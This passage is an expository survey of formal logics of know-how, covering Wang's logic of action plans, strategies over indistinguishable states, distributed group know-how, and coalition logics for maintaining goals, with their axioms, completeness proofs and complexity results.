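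Broersen and colleagues also argue that the names of actions should not matter. Someone might call flipping the switch "turning the light on" in one state and "turning it off" in the other. ATL with imperfect information requires the same actions to be available in states that look alike, so this renaming would force the modeller to treat the states as distinguishable. In their own logic, the modeller specifies directly which combinations of states and actions seem the same to Ann, so renaming an action has no effect. This requires the modeller to decide which actions in different states count as the same from Ann's point of view.

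The system covers only the knowledge of individual agents, so it cannot express the know-how of a coalition that pools its information. Some plausible laws are also not provable in it, such as the law that if J sees to it that φ will be true in the next state, then φ is settled in that state. Such laws hold in the branching-time models that philosophers of action normally use. The complete set of laws for those models has no finite axiomatisation if there are three or more agents, and no algorithm can decide which formulas are satisfiable in them.

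## Know-how that takes several steps

If plans may have any number of steps, an agent that knows how to come to know how to achieve p should already know how to achieve p. One-step logics lack this law of composition because the combined plan may take two steps. Two logics of longer plans contain versions of it, one for fixed lists of actions and one for strategies that assign an action to each class of states the agent cannot tell apart. The version for strategies seems to contradict the result that Transitivity fails for memoryless agents.

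### Lists of actions

Wang's language adds one operator, Kh(ψ, φ), to propositional logic. It means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if some list of actions is strongly executable from every state where ψ is true and always ends in a state where φ is true. The precondition ψ allows for obstacles that do not affect know-how. For example, a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake, given the ingredients. The plan must be certain to work, so someone who wins the lottery by luck did not know how to win it.

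Whether Kh(ψ, φ) is true does not depend on the agent's current state. As in the version with intermediate constraints, the language can express that φ is true in every state, here by Kh(¬φ, ⊥). Wang abbreviates this as Uφ. Besides the tautologies, the axioms are:

- Composition: Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q).
- Empty plan: U(p → q) → Kh(p, q).
- Two laws for U: Up → p, and Up ∧ U(p → q) → Uq.
- Two laws that make know-how independent of the state: Kh(p, q) → UKh(p, q), and ¬Kh(p, q) → U¬Kh(p, q).

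The rules are modus ponens, substitution, and deriving Uφ from φ.

Empty plan corresponds to Armstrong's Reflexivity, and Composition to Transitivity. Augmentation has no counterpart, because an agent that follows a fixed list of actions cannot notice that it is already at its goal. Suppose there is only one action, which leads from p to q and from both q and r into a sink. Then Kh(p, q) is true, but Kh(p ∨ r, q ∨ r) is false because the agent would have to act in p and do nothing in r.

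Completeness is harder to prove here than for some other kinds of knowledge. As *Beyond knowing that* (2016) points out, two contrasting states are enough to show that an agent does not know whether something is true, but refuting a know-how statement requires ruling out every possible plan.

In Wang's canonical system, each statement Kh(ψ, φ) in the given maximal consistent set provides an action that leads from every state where ψ is true to every state where φ is true. So the statements in the set are true, with plans of at most one step. For the converse, suppose that a list of k such actions, from ψ₁ to φ₁, from ψ₂ to φ₂ and so on, leads from all the ψ-states to φ-states. If there is at least one ψ-state, then Kh(ψ, φ) follows in stages:

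1. The agent can perform the first action in every ψ-state, so ψ₁ is true in all of them. This gives U(ψ → ψ₁), and hence Kh(ψ, φ₁).
2. The first action may lead to any φ₁-state, and the agent must be able to continue from there. So U(φ₁ → ψ₂) holds, which gives Kh(φ₁, φ₂), and Composition gives Kh(ψ, φ₂).
3. The same step leads to Kh(ψ, φₖ). The plan may end in any φₖ-state, so φ is true in all of them, and Kh(ψ, φ) follows.

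Areces and colleagues proved that satisfiability for this logic is NP-complete, so it is no harder than for propositional logic. A set of positive statements Kh(ψ, χ) is satisfiable if some system makes, for each statement, ψ false everywhere or χ true somewhere, because one can then add a one-step plan for each statement. A set of negative statements ¬Kh(ψ, χ) is satisfiable if some system has, for each statement, a state where ψ is true and χ is false. If that system has no transitions, the agent has only the empty plan, which fails. The difficulty is in combining the two kinds of statement, because Composition can make them conflict.

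Demri and Fervari showed that model checking is PSPACE-complete, and so potentially harder than satisfiability. Areces and colleagues describe this as truly uncommon. To show that a formula is satisfiable, one can choose a system with short plans, but model checking starts from a given system, which may require long ones.

### Strategies on classes

An agent following a fixed list of actions cannot use what it learns along the way. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig et al., 2017) gives the example of a doctor whose patient is in pain and may have an allergy. Pills cure a patient without the allergy, but may not help one who has it. Surgery cures a patient with the allergy and is not an option for anyone else. The doctor can test for the allergy and then choose the right treatment, but no fixed list of actions works in both cases.

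The language has an operator K for what the agent knows and an operator Kh for what it knows how to achieve. Both depend on the current state. A strategy assigns actions to classes of states, and each action must be possible in every state of its class. A strategy may leave some classes without an action, and the agent stops when it reaches one of them.

An execution is a sequence of classes. One class may follow another if the assigned action leads from at least one state of the first to at least one state of the second. Then

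Khp is true in a state w if there is a strategy whose executions from the class of w all stop after finitely many steps, in classes where p is true in every state.

The axioms are the tautologies, the usual laws for the knowledge of a single agent, and five laws about know-how:

- Doing nothing: Kp → Khp.
- Known success: Khp → KhKp.
- Introspection: Khp → KKhp.
- Composition: KhKhp → Khp.
- No impossible goal: ¬Kh⊥.

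Besides modus ponens and substitution, one rule derives Kφ from φ, and another derives Khφ → Khψ from φ → ψ.

There is no law for combining two goals, because an agent may know how to achieve each one without knowing how to achieve both together. For example, knowing how to get drunk and knowing how to drive does not imply knowing how to drive while drunk.

Fervari and colleagues point out that two of the axioms would be wrong for other kinds of agent or know-how. Known success may fail for a forgetful agent, who may know how to get drunk but not how to reach a state of knowing that they are drunk. Composition fails if know-how means having a skill, as in "knowing how to swim". Someone who can sign up for an excellent course knows how to come to know how to swim, but does not yet know how to swim. The composition axiom concerns goals such as having swum across a lake, for which taking the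 course can be part of the plan.

### Why the five-room example does not refute Composition

In the five-room example, an agent without memory can get from x to y and from y to z, but not from x to z. Let p be true only in z. If Kh meant navigability for memoryless strategies, Khp would be true in y, so KhKhp would be true in x. But Khp would be false in x, so composition would be false.

But under the definition of Fervari and colleagues, Khp is false in y. Either action leads from y to the class a, which contains a1 and a2. If a strategy assigns action 0 to this class, the agent may go back and forth between y and a forever. If it assigns action 1, the agent moves to z from a2 but to x from a1. From x, the agent can only stop, stay where it is or return to a, so no strategy is sure to reach z.

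Khp is therefore true only in z, where the agent has nothing left to do. KhKhp is also true only in z, so the example does not refute Composition.

The two definitions differ on whether the strategy "always 1" works. Deuser and Naumov consider the states the agent actually passes through. From y, these are a2 and then z, so the strategy works. Fervari and colleagues require the agent to allow for every state in its current class at each step, even states it could not have reached. When the agent enters a, it must therefore allow for a1, although action 1 in y always leads to a2.

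A memoryless agent can make twelve journeys between classes in this building, and ten of them remain possible under the stricter definition. It excludes the journeys from y to x and from y to z. Both rely on the agent being in a particular one of the two look-alike rooms.

The stricter definition can also exclude a strategy that works from every state of a class. For example, the earlier strategy repeats an action that leads from r1 to the look-alike room r2, and from r2 to the goal. Since the action can lead from the class back to itself, there is an infinite execution that never leaves the class, so the agent does not count as knowing how to reach the goal.

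In finite systems, the two definitions agree if the classes already reflect everything the agent could remember. The precise condition is that whenever an action leads from s to t, every state that looks like t can result from the same action in some state that looks like s. One can then trace any execution backwards through actual states. The five-room example violates the condition because action 1 leads from y to a2 but not to a1.

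Fervari and colleagues say that planning usually assumes perfect recall, but they do not require it in their systems. They leave open whether requiring it would change the logic.

Both versions of Composition are sound. The version for lists is sound because an agent that follows a list remembers its place in it. An agent that follows a strategy on classes has no such memory, but that version is still sound because the agent doesn't need to remember how it reached a class.

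### Merging the strategies

If a strategy on classes works from one class, it also works from every class it can pass through on the way, because the rest of an execution is itself an execution from the class reached so far. This property fails under Deuser and Naumov's definition, where "always 1" works from y but not from a.

This property makes it possible to combine strategies that assign different actions to the same class. For example, suppose the agent can recognise each of these rooms:

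| Room | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| start | left or right | left or right |
| left | hall | goal |
| right | hall | hall |
| hall | goal | left |

From the left room, the strategy "always 0" leads through the hall to the goal. From the right room, "always 1" leads through the hall and then the left room to the goal. Combining the two strategies can fail, because an agent that plays 0 in the left room and 1 in the hall moves back and forth between them forever.

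The solution is to give priority to one strategy, which sets action 0 in the left room and the hall. The strategy for the right room then supplies only the action in the right room itself. That action moves the agent to the hall, where the strategy with priority takes it to the goal. The action at the start can be any action.

In general, suppose that a strategy σ leads to several classes in all of which Khp is true. Each of these classes has its own strategy for p. Fervari and colleagues merge them as follows:

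1. Put the classes in an order, and discard every action that a strategy assigns to a class it cannot pass through from its own starting class.
2. Go through the strategies in order. Add each action unless its class already has an action or is one where an earlier strategy stops.
3. Add the actions of σ in the same way.

The agent stops only where it knows that p is true. If it leaves the route of one strategy, it either joins the route of an earlier one, which also works from there, or enters a class where an earlier strategy has already achieved p. It can switch only to earlier strategies, so it switches only finitely many times. If there are infinitely many classes, the proof uses the axiom of choice to put them in a suitable order.

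We can also see why Composition holds in finite systems by treating each class as a single state of a new system. The agent always knows its state in the new system, and each action's possible effects include everything it could lead to from any state in the old class. As shown earlier, an agent that recognises every state of a finite system can combine journeys without memory.

### How Composition is used in the completeness proof

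The canonical system for the logic of Fervari and colleagues has an action for every formula φ that the agent may know how to achieve. In a state where the agent knows how to achieve φ but does not know that φ is true, this action may lead to any state whose set contains Kφ. The principles Known success and No impossible goal ensure that such a state exists. The agent then reaches φ in one step and stops.

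For the converse, suppose that a strategy for φ succeeds from some state whose set does not contain Khφ. The proof shows that the environment could then keep the agent from ever stopping.

Let ψ be the action the strategy prescribes, and suppose Khφ were in the set of every state the action could lead to. Those are exactly the states whose sets contain Kψ, so Kψ → Khφ would be provable. The rule for Kh then gives KhKψ → KhKhφ. Since Khψ → KhKψ by Known success and KhKhφ → Khφ by Composition, Khψ → Khφ would also be provable. But the agent can perform the action only where it knows how to achieve ψ, so Khφ would already be in the current state's set.

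So Khφ always fails in some possible next state. The strategy cannot stop there, because it stops only where φ is known, and Kφ implies Khφ. An execution can therefore continue through such states forever, which contradicts the assumption that all executions are finite.

The proof covers infinite sets of premises, so the logic is strongly complete, unlike ATL. The language has no operator for the next step, and no set of its formulas can express that a goal takes more than one step. This is because every satisfiable set is true somewhere in a canonical system where one step is always enough.

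The logic is also decidable, because restricting the construction to a formula φ and its parts gives a system of at most 2^(2|φ|) states, where |φ| is the length of φ. *Tableaux for the Logic of Strategically Knowing How* (2023) extends the logic to several agents, each with its own actions and classes, and presents a tableau method for it. According to *Knowing How to Plan* (2021), Li and Wang found that logics of this kind share core laws that do not depend on the exact notion of a plan.

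### Know-how distributed in a group

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, extend strategies on classes to groups whose members pool their information. A group may be able to do more than its members can do separately. They distinguish three sources of group actions:

- Some actions belong only to the whole group. Two people can carry a couch around a corner, but neither can do it alone.
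- A group can use any action of its members or smaller groups. One mathematician may know how to prove a lemma, and another how to derive a theorem from it.
- Separate subgroups can act at the same time. Two doctors may give independent treatments for a patient's two illnesses. The possible results are those that both actions allow.

An agent cannot take part in two actions at once.

Pooling information can give a group know-how even when its members could act separately. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, two doctors see a patient who has two illnesses. Each doctor is sure of only one illness, and the right treatment for it depends on whether the patient also has the other. Neither doctor knows which treatment to give, but together they can work out that the patient has both illnesses and choose a pair of treatments that cures them.

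A strategy for a group G assigns group actions to the classes of states that G's members cannot distinguish even when they pool their information. The rest of the definition is the same as for one agent. K_Gφ again expresses distributed knowledge, and Kh_Gφ means that the group knows how to achieve φ.

The five laws about know-how hold for every group, as do the usual laws of distributed knowledge. Three more axioms complete the system:

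- Growth: Kh_Gφ → Kh_Hφ, where G ⊆ H.
- Empty group: Kh_∅φ → K_∅φ.
- Monotonicity: K_∅(φ → ψ) → K_∅(Kh_Gφ → Kh_Gψ).

The empty group has no actions, so it can achieve only what is already true. As before, K_∅φ means that φ is true in every state.

These axioms yield a law for passing on a task, as in the case of the two mathematicians. If i knows how to bring about a state in which j knows how to achieve p, then i and j together know how to achieve p:

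1. Kh_jp → Kh_{i,j}p, by Growth.
2. Kh_iKh_jp → Kh_iKh_{i,j}p, from line 1 by Monotonicity, since line 1 is true in every state.
3. Kh_iKh_{i,j}p → Kh_{i,j}Kh_{i,j}p, by Growth.
4. Kh_iKh_jp → Kh_{i,j}p, from lines 2 and 3 by Composition.

In ATL, the corresponding law for joining plans fails under subjective ability, even for a fixed coalition with perfect recall. In that setting, each coalition member must act on its own information, while the groups in Liu and Wang's work share what they know at every step.

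### Why cooperation fails

In the one-step logic of Naumov and Tao, disjoint coalitions can always combine their know-how. The corresponding law here would be

Kh_Gφ ∧ Kh_Hψ → Kh_{G∪H}(φ ∧ ψ), where G and H are disjoint.

Liu and Wang give two reasons why it is not valid. One is that the groups may need different numbers of steps, and the first group's goal may no longer be true when the second group reaches its own.

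The other is that the groups' actions may be incompatible. Suppose one agent knows how to open a door and another knows how to close it. Cooperation would imply that together they know how to make it both open and closed.

In a one-step coalition logic, the two agents could not both have this know-how, because each would have to succeed whatever the other did. Liu and Wang's systems can change when just one group acts, and nobody outside the group affects the result. So Kh_Gφ describes what G can achieve without interference.

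The completeness proof has to prevent groups from gaining abilities through cooperation that they should not have. If one agent has an action for p and another has one for q, performing both might achieve p ∧ q, even though the given maximal consistent set contains the statement that the pair does not know how to achieve it.

Liu and Wang avoid this by unravelling the system into a tree. A state is a path of maximal consistent sets, and each step is labelled with an action and a group that cannot distinguish the two neighbouring states. Exactly one action leads to each state except the root. A joint action would require two different actions to lead to the same state, so no joint action is possible in the tree.

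Sometimes a step is needed only for its action, or only because two states look alike. The unneeded label can then be trivial, because the empty group cannot distinguish any states and every nonempty group has an action for the goal ⊤. The rest of the proof follows the single-agent case, again using Composition to construct an infinite execution.

The tree satisfies every consistent set of formulas without any joint actions, so the same axioms would be complete even if separate subgroups could never act at the same time. Liu and Wang prove strong completeness but leave open whether the logic is decidable.

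### Keeping a goal true

Some goals require the agents to preserve a condition rather than bring it about. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Coalition Power in Epistemic Transition Systems*, give a complete logic for such goals. Here M_Cφ means that coalition C knows how to keep φ true indefinitely, starting now. As in their one-step logic, all the agents vote at once, and C must succeed however the others vote.

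Naumov and Tao require strategies to be executable and verifiable. A strategy is executable if it is uniform with respect to the pooled information of coalition C, and verifiable if C always knows that φ is still true. Formally, C needs a strategy such that φ is true in every state of every class an execution can reach, including the starting class.

Suppose the agent in the five-room example starts in y, and p is true in every room except a2. If the agent always plays 0, it moves back and forth between y and a1, so p stays true. In ATL, it therefore has the subjective ability to keep p true. But Mp is false in y, because both actions lead from y to the class a, where the agent cannot rule out that it is in a2.

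Naumov and Tao do not assume perfect memory, so the agent cannot be assumed to remember having played 0. In their model, whatever an agent remembers must already affect which states it can distinguish.

Besides the tautologies and the laws of distributed knowledge, there are four axioms:

- Empty Coalition: K_∅φ → M_∅φ.
- Knowledge: M_Cφ → K_Cφ.
- Persistence: M_Cφ → M_CM_Cφ.
- Cooperation: M_C(φ → ψ) → (M_Dφ → M_{C∪D}ψ), where C and D are disjoint.

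The rules are modus ponens and deriving M_Cφ from φ. Several laws from the logics of reaching a goal reappear here in reverse:

| | Reaching a goal | Maintaining a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to knowledge | Kp → Khp | Mp → Kp |
| Law about the strategy | KhKhp → Khp | Mp → MMp |
| Its converse, which is derivable | Khp → KhKhp | MMp → Mp |
| When the agent must know that p is true | when it stops | at every step |
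| Can disjoint groups combine their goals? | not always | yes |

Proving Composition requires merging different strategies. Proving Persistence does not, because a strategy that keeps φ true from now on also keeps it true from any later class it reaches. Persistence and Knowledge together imply M_Cφ → K_CM_Cφ, so a coalition that can maintain a condition knows that it can.

Cooperation holds because timing is not a problem. If C keeps φ → ψ true and D keeps φ true, both hold at every step, and so does ψ. The coalitions can follow their strategies at the same time because they have no members in common and every possible result of their combined votes is a possible result of each coalition's own votes.

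Like the proof for one-step know-how, the completeness proof uses a tree of maximal consistent sets with a coalition on each edge. Each agent votes for a formula and names a coalition. If M_Cφ is in a state's set and all members of C vote for φ and name C, then φ must be in the next state's set.

To keep φ true, Naumov and Tao have the members of C vote for φ at every step. Their definition guarantees that φ is true after one such vote, but not that C can still maintain it. The members should instead vote for K_CM_Cφ. Persistence, Knowledge and Cooperation imply M_CK_CM_Cφ, so after this vote C knows that it can still maintain φ, and it can repeat the vote forever.

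If M_Cψ is not in a state's set, then for every way C can vote, the canonical system contains a next state where ψ is false. Otherwise the formulas that C's members could force would together imply ψ, and M_Cψ would be in the set by Cooperation. So a coalition that cannot maintain a condition may fail after a single step. The proof needs no counterpart to ATL's induction axiom for "always". That axiom relates long-term abilities to single steps, which cannot be described in this language.
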